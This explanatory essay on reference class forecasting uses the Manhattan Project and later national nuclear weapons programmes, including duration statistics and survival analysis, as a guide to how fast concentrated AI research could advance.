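# How Fast Concentrated Research Turns Theory into Dangerous Technology: Past Programmes as a Guide to the Speed of AI

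## What does it mean to forecast from a reference class?

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar past cases to estimate how a new one will go. Planners use it mostly to predict the cost and duration of large projects such as railways and dams. Some researchers now look to past projects for help with the harder question of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could advance if enough experts and money were devoted to it. The best-known past case is the atomic bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938, and the United States had a working bomb about six and a half years later, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

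The Manhattan Project involved far more people than the few brilliant experts in the popular story. Ord puts peak employment at a little over 125,000 people, in June 1944, and cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the country. Even so, seven years is a very short time to turn a laboratory finding into a weapon that destroys cities. If AI can move at a similar pace, governments and companies may have only a few years to prepare.

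Many precautions are slow to put in place. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, that research programmes take years to mature and that better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes need years of legislative and administrative work. Under the shortest timelines they consider credible, many such preparations would come too late. Preparing too early diverts money from present problems, and premature rules can impose compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than start-ups. An estimate of how fast AI could move therefore helps in deciding which precautions to start now and which can wait.

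AI systems in late 2026 write software, work through long tasks with little supervision and do part of the research behind their own successors. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that a model from the AI company Anthropic could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and has guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Progress is uneven. In *AI #197*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the intelligence but is a step back in many kinds of usefulness.

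Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, summarised by Sarma and colleagues, gave 2047 as the median date for an even chance that machines outperform humans at every task. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. By then, roughly, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, relays a call from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to pause until alignment and security are much better, and notes that there are many sceptics. Sarma and colleagues observe that most of the methods behind such dates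 use technical details and trends within AI. The history of other technologies offers a separate way to check these forecasts.

### The inside view and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand. For someone forecasting the sales of a new novel, it includes what they know about the author, the style and the plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases usually turn out, such as the sales figures of novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky later called reasoning from the particulars of the case the inside view, and starting from the record of similar cases the outside view.

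Most people lean towards the inside view, which leads them to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. It arises partly because small risks add up. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. If there are ten independent mishaps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35 per cent. Adding a margin for delay seldom solves the problem, because the new estimate stays too close to the original.

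Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's education ministry. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that none he could think of had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years.

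It is easy to overlook the 40 per cent of teams that never finished. The range of seven to ten years covers only the teams that did, so a forecast based on that range alone would be too optimistic even if the range were exactly right.

One anecdote proves little, and Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the final eight years a fluke, but experiments give firmer support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts a study that Dan Lovallo and Kahneman described in 2003. Students entering a college expected, on average, to outperform 84 per cent of their peers. A second group, who were first asked about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, gave average ratings 20 per cent lower, though they were still overconfident. Few planners make this kind of comparison unprompted. An earlier article by Kahneman and Lovallo, *Timid Choices and Bold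 Forecasts*, describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Flyvbjerg reviewed several hundred forecasts for transport projects and found none that used a reference class.

In all these examples the outside view makes the forecast more pessimistic, but the method doesn't require that. A forecaster who uses wartime weapons projects as the reference class could well estimate a shorter time for AI than a cautious AI researcher working from the details of the field.

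### From a record to a forecast

Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

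For example, railways cost on average 44.7 per cent more in real terms than planners forecast, according to Flyvbjerg's figures. A planner who estimates that a new line will cost £1 billion would therefore start from about £1.45 billion.

The planner may believe that this particular line will do better than the average. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises against acting on such a belief without strong evidence, since adjustments can let the original bias back in. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a formula for the size of the adjustment:

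forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this kind and actual outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the editor can pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that success rate into a rough value of ρ by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor who picks no better than chance has a ρ of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

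Expertise narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one might expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case equals the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's predictions and the actual outcomes. If ρ is 0.4, the range for the single case is only about 8 per cent narrower than the range for the class.

Both parts of this calculation are weak for AI. Nobody can compute ρ for predictions of human-level AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no such prediction has yet come due. The statistics of the class also rest on few cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects, while Ord's study of the atomic bomb compares the efforts of five wartime powers.

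The method's developers recognised some of these limits. Kahneman and Tversky describe many prediction problems as "essentially unique", such as predicting when doctors will have an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new technologies. Both warnings may apply to AI.

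Kahneman and Tversky suggest a partial way around the problem, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of two very different development projects may have little in common, but one can compare the percentage by which each went over budget. Similarly, an atomic bomb and an AI system have almost nothing in common as objects, but one can measure the time each took between two comparable events.

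### The reference class problem

A sixty-year-old woman who smokes and swims every morning belongs to the classes of sixty-year-old women, smokers and daily swimmers. Each class has its own average lifespan, and the statistics don't determine which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that versions of the problem arise under the main definitions of probability, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by switching definitions. Many philosophers had thought it arose only for people who define probability as a frequency.

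*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* offers a partial reply. Statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, but they cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can therefore use these tools, whereas a forecaster who wants to know when AI will reach some threshold has only one case to predict.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher could compare a new book with all books of the same general type, with other books on the same topic, or with earlier books by the same author. The widest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one could easily fall outside their range.

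The forecast for AI depends heavily on the reference class. It is a few years if AI resembles a wartime weapons project, but much longer if AI resembles electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They also doubt how useful any such comparison is, because human-level AI has no precedent. Ord is more hopeful and treats the atomic bomb as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, but he warns that there is no reason to expect events to unfold in quite the same way again.

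Some of the gap between the figures for the bomb and electricity arises because the first ends when the weapon first exists and the second ends when a whole economy has changed. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate three stages: a capability first exists, then people use it widely, then society changes measurably. Comparing durations means little unless both end at the same stage.

### When to start the clock and when to stop it

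The most relevant class for the question about AI is the concentrated effort, or crash programme, in which one sponsor gathers experts and money around a single technical goal and pays extra to reach it sooner. The United States, for instance, paid for two quite different types of atomic bomb at the same time.

A few nuclear terms will recur. In fission, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy. In a chain reaction, neutrons from each split nucleus split others, so the energy released grows exponentially. Uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, can fuel a bomb once engineers have separated it from the rest. Plutonium, a man-made element produced from uranium in a nuclear reactor, can be used instead.

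One can time a concentrated effort from any of four starting points. The dates given here for the American bomb follow Ord.

- The first idea is the moment when someone sees how the technology might work. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933.
- The key discovery is the finding that makes the idea look practicable, in this case Hahn's discovery of fission in December 1938.
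- The first official project begins when a government or other sponsor sets up an organisation to pursue the goal. The US government established its Uranium Committee in October 1939.
- The major commitment is the date from which the project has top priority and a budget to match. For the bomb this was September 1942, when Leslie Groves took charge.

The end point is the first successful test or operational use of a working device, which for the atomic bomb came in July 1945. The starting point matters because the bomb took about twelve years from the first idea but only about three from the major commitment. A forecast that applies either figure to AI has to count from the matching event in AI's development.

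## How long did the first atomic bomb take, and where did the time go?

The first atomic explosion came twelve years after Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction. For about the first nine of those years, the United States had not yet made an all-out effort to build a bomb. That time was spent waiting for a scientific discovery that nobody could schedule, and then getting a government to act on it.

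### From an idea to a committee, 1933 to 1939

In the autumn of 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of a lecture in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the day, dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard disliked such pronouncements and soon thought of a way it might be done. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron split it, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Ord notes some dispute about exactly when Szilard had the idea and how complete it was.

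Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and his experiments did not find one. Uranium was such an element, and in 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split its atoms but believed they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack proposed the correct explanation that year, but she had no proof and little influence. Another four years passed before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, identified the fragments. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out the basic theory within weeks.

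The chain reaction was easy to see once fission was known. By Ord's account, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw it independently within about a week.

Szilard, who had moved to New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), reports that an adviser, Alexander Sachs, presented the letter to Roosevelt more than two months later, on 11 October. Roosevelt decided the next day to act. He put Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of a Uranium Committee, which first met on 21 October.

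### Three years of minor commitment

The committee's first recommendation led the government to spend $6,000 in February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the university research in 1939 and 1940. Even Fermi, who was working on a reactor at Columbia University, thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely.

A second possible bomb material emerged in May 1940. The physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft article on how the common form of uranium might be turned into a new element that could release explosive energy. Szilard realised that chemists could separate this element from uranium, which would be far easier than isolating uranium-235. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California, Berkeley, identified the element, plutonium, in February 1941, and by May had shown that it underwent fission more readily than uranium-235.

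The organisation moved more slowly than the science. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, but Briggs filed its report away without showing it to the American scientists. They learned of the results from Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, who flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Roosevelt approved a bomb on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in June he assigned the Army to build the plants. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once.

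On 17 September 1942 the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to obtain the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority rating for the project's materials.

Ord blames much of the delay on a badly run committee with few resources, and thinks that Vannevar Bush, who supervised government science from 1940, also held the project back. Gosling criticises Bush less. Bush ordered repeated reviews because the early ones gave him no evidence that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. Both accounts suggest that better management would have saved time, though probably less than three years. In October 1939 nobody had identified plutonium, and until 1941 the American scientists misunderstood a basic requirement of a uranium bomb. Even with unlimited money in 1939, a project would have had to spend some of the next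 two years discovering these things.

### Three years of major commitment

Groves wanted a bomb in time for the war and accepted waste to get it. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants, the small trial versions that manufacturers normally build first, and go straight to full-sized factories. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day Fermi's team, by then in Chicago, first showed that a chain reaction would work by starting the world's first reactor, at a power of half a watt. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, observes that the government had approved the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations.

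On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved detailed plans that included about $500 million of spending. The final bill was roughly four times that. The main steps that followed, with dates from Gosling, were these:

- **February 1943:** Construction starts on the first uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.
- **March 1943:** Researchers begin arriving at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the laboratory that designed the bombs.
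- **August 1943:** Work begins on the first plutonium-producing reactor at Hanford, in Washington state.
- **July 1944:** Los Alamos abandons its first design for a plutonium bomb and reorganises around a much harder one, called implosion.
- **September 1944:** The first Hanford reactor starts up.
- **February 1945:** Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from the project's plants.
- **16 July 1945:** The Trinity test in New Mexico sets off a plutonium bomb.
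- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

Gosling writes in an earlier edition, *The Manhattan Project* (1999), that taking a product from laboratory research to delivery in two and a half years would be a major industrial achievement for any large organisation. Ord finds it striking that two such different weapons were used within three days of each other, and credits accurate timetabling and a willingness to spend more on whichever bomb fell behind. The timing is a little less remarkable given that the plutonium design had already been tested successfully three weeks before Hiroshima.

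### The same history from four starting points

| Starting point | Date | Years to the Trinity test | Years to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea: Szilard's chain reaction | Autumn 1933 | about 12 | about 12 |
| Key discovery: fission | December 1938 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| First official project: the Uranium Committee | October 1939 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Major commitment: Groves and top priority | September 1942 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

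The last row depends on which step counts as the major commitment. Gosling writes that no single decision created the project, and describes several steps that could qualify. The Trinity test came 3.5 years after Roosevelt's approval in January 1942, 3.1 years after his June order to involve the Army, and 2.5 years after his December approval of the construction plans. September 1942 is a sensible starting point because the project gained both its manager and its priority that month, but forecasters should treat the figure as roughly three years.

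Ord divides the time since the discovery of fission into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. (By the calendar, the first period was closer to ten months.) Spending was $15 million in the second period and about $1.8 billion in the third. According to monthly figures that a reader posted beneath Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the project's spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. At that rate, it spent as much in a little over four days as had been spent in the whole second period.

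The same figures show how long a large organisation takes to increase its spending. In the first twelve months after Groves took over, the project spent about $130 million, or 7 per cent of its total spending to the end of August 1945. The second year accounted for 49 per cent and the third for 44 per cent. Groves had top priority from the start, but he could not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factories until he had sites, designs and contractors. Someone who judged the programme by its spending in early 1943 would have badly underestimated it.

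### What had to be in place

Ord sets out the requirements for a bomb as a diagram in which each part breaks down into smaller ones. Some parts are joined by AND, which means that a country needed all of them. Others are joined by OR, which means that any one would do. At the top level the diagram amounts to this:

bomb = fission AND chain reaction AND major political commitment AND (uranium bomb OR plutonium bomb)

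Each type of bomb also had its own requirements. The uranium bomb needed the right basic idea, a fairly simple weapon design and a supply of uranium-235, which any one of several methods could provide. The plutonium bomb needed its own basic idea, a supply of plutonium and the implosion design.

Physicists knew about fission and the chain reaction by early 1939, Turner proposed a plutonium bomb in May 1940, and the United States made its major commitment in September 1942. The plutonium path next required a reactor, which needed either graphite or a rare form of water called heavy water to slow neutrons down (the OR in the diagram). The Americans chose graphite and built heavy-water plants only as insurance. They then had to build full-sized reactors, which began running in September 1944, and chemical plants to extract the plutonium, which they finished that December. The last requirement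 was implosion, which occupied Los Alamos until the summer of 1945. A plutonium bomb needed every one of these steps, so progress on the others could not have made up for a missing one.

The diagram leaves out the order of the steps, as Ord acknowledges, so it does not show how long the bomb should take. Two tasks done at the same time take only as long as the slower one, but their durations add up if one has to wait for the other. Los Alamos began designing bombs in April 1943, nearly two years before it received any plutonium from the plants, so most of the design work added nothing to the total. Extracting the plutonium, however, had to wait until a reactor had run. The Trinity test came nearly ten months after the first Hanford reactor started.

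Ord also grades each requirement by difficulty:

- **Easy:** almost every major power could do it in less than a year.
- **Medium:** some of the powers failed, or lost years.
- **Hard:** even the world's leading experts, working together, needed about a year.
- **Extreme:** it required either years of research by scientists in many countries or an industrial project bigger than any before it.

Ord based these grades on how long each step took, how many of the wartime programmes failed at it, and his own reading of the details. He had only five programmes to compare, and only one succeeded, so the grades are informed judgements, not measurements. They show that a step can be extremely difficult in two different ways.

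### Insight and grind

Ord calls these two kinds of difficulty insight and grind. Insight is sudden progress that very talented people can make, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less-skilled labour. Most tasks involve some of both.

Discovering fission depended almost entirely on insight. Laboratories had the equipment to produce fission from 1934, and Fermi's team did produce it, but nobody understood the result for four years. Isolating enough uranium-235 mostly took labour. The principles were known by 1940, but a vast amount of construction and plant operation remained. The uranium bomb was scientifically simpler than the plutonium bomb but cost about three times as much.

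The distinction helps explain why the programme's stages took such different lengths of time. A sponsor with enough money can speed up grind by hiring more workers and building more plants, but insight is harder to buy. Ord points out that scientists cost the project little but were in very short supply, since radar and other war work needed them too. No country could have trained or recruited many more first-rate physicists in the six and a half years available. The United States had an unusual number, thanks to its well-funded universities and the many Jewish scientists Hitler had driven out of Europe.

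Some of the work after September 1942 still depended on new insight, though. The implosion problem became critical in July 1944, when the project was already near its peak and had spent about half its money. Ord thinks Los Alamos would probably not have solved it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. If the solution had taken another year, the plutonium bomb would not have been ready before the war ended, however much Groves spent at Hanford.

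Windows on Theory argues instead that the cost of a new technology falls exponentially as general knowledge improves, so that a given goal passes from impossible to inevitable. On this view, the Manhattan Project was so expensive because it attempted the bomb just as it was becoming possible. The essay's main evidence is that other countries later built bombs, or came close, for much less. That fits the idea that the Americans paid heavily for speed, but later builders also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans did not know until July 1945. A single project cannot show how much of the saving came from better technology rather than from that knowledge.

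### Was it a small group of experts?

The popular picture of the bomb as the work of a few brilliant experts is fairly accurate for the years before 1942. A handful of physicists had the main ideas, did the first experiments and lobbied the government, on a tiny budget compared with later spending.

During the three years that produced the bomb, the Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000, but many more people took part because turnover was very high. At Hanford, an average of 20 per cent of the construction workers left every month, some because of illness or poor conditions and others because managers dismissed them. Allowing for such turnover, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The US National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at more than 500,000 over five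 years.

Ord's figure of about 220,000 person-years is a better measure of effort for comparing projects than the peak or total number of workers, because so many people stayed only briefly. Divided by Wellerstein's total, it implies that the average worker stayed for less than six months. About two thirds of the person-years went into construction.

Los Alamos, the setting for most accounts of the bomb, was a small part of the project. Wellerstein finds that it barely shows on a chart of the project's workforce, with a couple of thousand people at most. Ord cites an estimate that a third to a half of the project's scientists worked there, which would mean 2,000 to 5,000 scientists. The two figures are hard to reconcile, although the chart counts only contractors' employees, and the missing military staff may explain some of the difference.

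The spending followed the same pattern. Ord estimates that Oak Ridge, which produced the uranium-235, took 60 per cent of the money, Hanford took 20 per cent, and Los Alamos and all other research and development took about 4 per cent each. The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge out of $1.89 billion, or 63 per cent. Ord's share is lower because his total includes the $76 million that the air force spent preparing bombers and crews. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein finds that nearly three quarters of the money went on construction rather than operation.

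Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, similarly told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have made one. Wellerstein suggests that secrecy helped create the impression that the bomb was mainly a scientific achievement. Much of the physics was already known around the world, so the government could publish it after the war. The engineering and chemistry behind the factories stayed secret, so the public read mostly about physicists.

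Research could have mattered a great deal despite its small share of the budget, because a discovery can cost almost nothing even when every later step depends on it. The figures do show, however, that a few thousand experts could not have built the bomb in three years by themselves.

Even so, a country as rich as the United States could afford it. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, and the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war. The United States spent roughly three times as much on tanks. Throughout the war, money on this scale was available to any project the president considered urgent enough, but he did not see the bomb that way until 1942.

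## How long did later nuclear weapons programmes take?

The Manhattan Project took about three years from its major commitment. No later government built a bomb faster, even though they all knew from the start that one would work. The successful projects that began in 1970 or later took more than twice as long, on average, as the earlier ones.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans compares 17 projects in which a government decided to build a bomb. The comparison excludes countries that only explored the option, such as Sweden, Switzerland and (in this classification) Nazi Germany. Hymans times each project from the decision until the country carried out its first successful nuclear test or, in rare cases, put working weapons into service without one. For failed projects, the timing ends when the government gave up.

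| Country | Decision | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Bomb | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Bomb | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Bomb | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Bomb | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Bomb | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Bomb | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Bomb | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb | 5 |
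| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved in about 2011 | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten later ones had done so when Hymans compiled the list. Setting Iran aside, if early and late projects had really had equal prospects, all seven early ones would have landed among the ten successes only about 1 per cent of the time. (That figure exaggerates the evidence somewhat if the contrast itself suggested 1970 as the dividing line.)

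Hymans puts the average time to a bomb at about seven years for the early successes and about 17 for the later ones. The durations in the table average 7.6 and 17.3 years. The second average is a poor summary because it covers only three countries, whose times were 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than Britain or France.

### How firm are the dates?

Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because governments hide their nuclear work and scholars disagree about what counts as a project. Most of the dates come from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Hymans removed Argentina, after concluding from a detailed study that it never tried to build a bomb, and added Yugoslavia, whose leader ordered one in 1974. Other scholars' lists differ in detail but have the same two trends.

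The starting point here is a government's decision to build a bomb, which is similar to the major commitment used for the Manhattan Project but looser. A government can make that decision without giving the work top priority or much money, so some of these projects were not crash programmes.

The choice of end point affects the measured length of a programme even more. Hymans (2010) argues in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* that the first successful test is the best available marker, while conceding that a country can have a bomb without testing it. Many analysts prefer an earlier marker, when a country has enough material for one weapon. By that reasoning, US intelligence concluded in 1993 that North Korea already had one or two bombs, which would make its project about 13 years long. North Korea first tested a device in 2006, but the explosion probably had less than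 a tenth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Hymans counts that test as a failure and uses the next one, in 2009, as the end point, which makes the project 29 years long.

### Three estimates from the same 17 projects

The ten successful projects took 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 9, 10, 15, 18 and 29 years, with a median of 7.5 years. Like the range of seven to ten years for Kahneman's textbook, this median suffers from survivorship bias because it leaves out the failures.

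Statisticians can also use the projects that did not finish. They call such a project a censored case, meaning that it stopped, or was still running, before anyone saw the outcome, so that only a minimum duration is known. Iran's 26 years without a bomb, for example, are evidence that a project can take longer than that. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works forward through the years in which a project succeeded:

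1. Count the projects still running at that point.
2. Work out what fraction of them did not succeed in that year.
3. Multiply the share of projects still without a bomb by that fraction.

In year 3, one of the 17 projects succeeded, which left 16/17, or 94 per cent, without a bomb. Five had succeeded by the end of year 6, leaving 71 per cent. Syria gave up in year 6 and South Korea in year 8, so only ten projects were still running in year 9, when China succeeded. Nine of the ten did not succeed that year, and 71 per cent × 9/10 is 64 per cent. The full calculation runs as follows:

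| Year | Projects still running | Successes | Estimated share still without a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 82% |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 56% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 44% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 17% |

The share falls below half in year 15, so the estimated median is 15 years, twice the figure for the successes alone. This estimate is fragile because only five projects were still running by then, and the one that succeeded that year was Israel's. Israel has never announced a test, so the date of its success is uncertain. If it had needed nine years instead of 15, the median would be ten.

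The method also assumes that the projects that stopped had the same prospects as those that continued. That is reasonable for patients who leave a medical trial because they move house, but governments often stop because the work is going badly. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), a magazine article based on the book, argues that leaders lose interest when their programmes are not running well. Yugoslavia's project, for example, achieved nothing. If the abandoned projects were mostly the weak ones, the true median for a government that persists is longer than 15 years.

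Iraq may be an exception, since the Gulf War of 1991 ended its project. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and fieldwork, writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks) that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. A success in 1995 would lower the median to 13 years. But Hymans thinks the Iraqi programme had already crumbled from within. Both agree that Libya's programme failed badly.

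The third approach treats abandonment as a final result. Eight of the 17 projects (47 per cent) had produced a bomb by year 15, and nine (53 per cent) by year 18. On this count, it took 18 years for half of all projects to succeed.

For a newly launched project whose sponsor might give up, 18 years is the best starting estimate of the time to success. The estimate of 15 years assumes that the sponsor never gives up, and is probably too short. The figure of 7.5 years applies only to a project already known to succeed. But all three figures combine two very different periods. Projects that began before 1970 took a median of six years, and none failed. Fewer than half of the later projects had succeeded.

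### Why did the later projects do worse?

Hymans blames the way leaders managed their scientists. A weapons project depends on large numbers of skilled people who work carefully and care about the result. Hymans argues that they work best when they have ample resources, control over their own methods and a sense of national pride. Strong state institutions make it hard for leaders to interfere. Where power is personal and officials have little protection, leaders tend to rely on threats, bribes and impossible deadlines. Most governments that have sought a bomb since the mid-1960s have been in developing countries, where state institutions are often weak.

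Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme in the 1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of one team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed machine broke on its first run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel also abruptly switched the programme to a different method of enriching uranium.

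Hymans considers several other explanations and finds each of them inadequate:

- **Technology:** Later projects should have been faster, because knowledge and equipment had spread. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find a bomb difficult. Most of the later projects also began in countries that already had a research reactor, which the first three nuclear powers did not.
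- **Treaties:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 closed off the easiest routes to a bomb, but inspections and export controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s. The slowdown had begun at least 20 years earlier.
- **Political will:** Several French prime ministers tried to bury the 1954 decision to build a bomb, yet France tested one less than six years after it.
- **Resources:** China succeeded despite poverty and famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil money.

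Hymans's answer on treaties is the least complete. Even a weakly enforced treaty can drive a project into secrecy, which makes the work harder to check and correct.

Other scholars accept that projects have slowed but doubt that management explains as much of the slowdown as Hymans claims. In a published debate on the book, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project in history under the kind of personal rule that Hymans's theory says should have ruined it. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly, since the speed of the American project is hard to explain without the Second World War. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, notes that Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress. Iraq was short of technical staff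 and industry. The same regime built missiles and chemical weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames the regime for the nuclear project's failure.

Hymans replied in the same debate that weak institutions make bad management likely but not certain. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the nuclear scientists from political interference, and the programme did well when the faction around Mao Zedong was losing influence. This defence is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Hymans judged the quality of each state's institutions from many kinds of evidence, and he admits that his procedure is hard to repeat. A scholar who already knows which projects failed may be quicker to see bad management in them.

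Braut-Hegghammer also blames weak institutions, but describes almost the opposite problem. Saddam and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, mostly did not interfere, and neither knew how the work was going. In 1985, Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the state could not fire anyone because it had too few scientists.

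Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, takes a middle position in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He studied 21 programmes to build centrifuges, the machines most often used to enrich uranium, and found that technology had stopped being a real barrier by the 1980s and that the remaining difficulty is running a research programme. But he names only Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. He says most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to.

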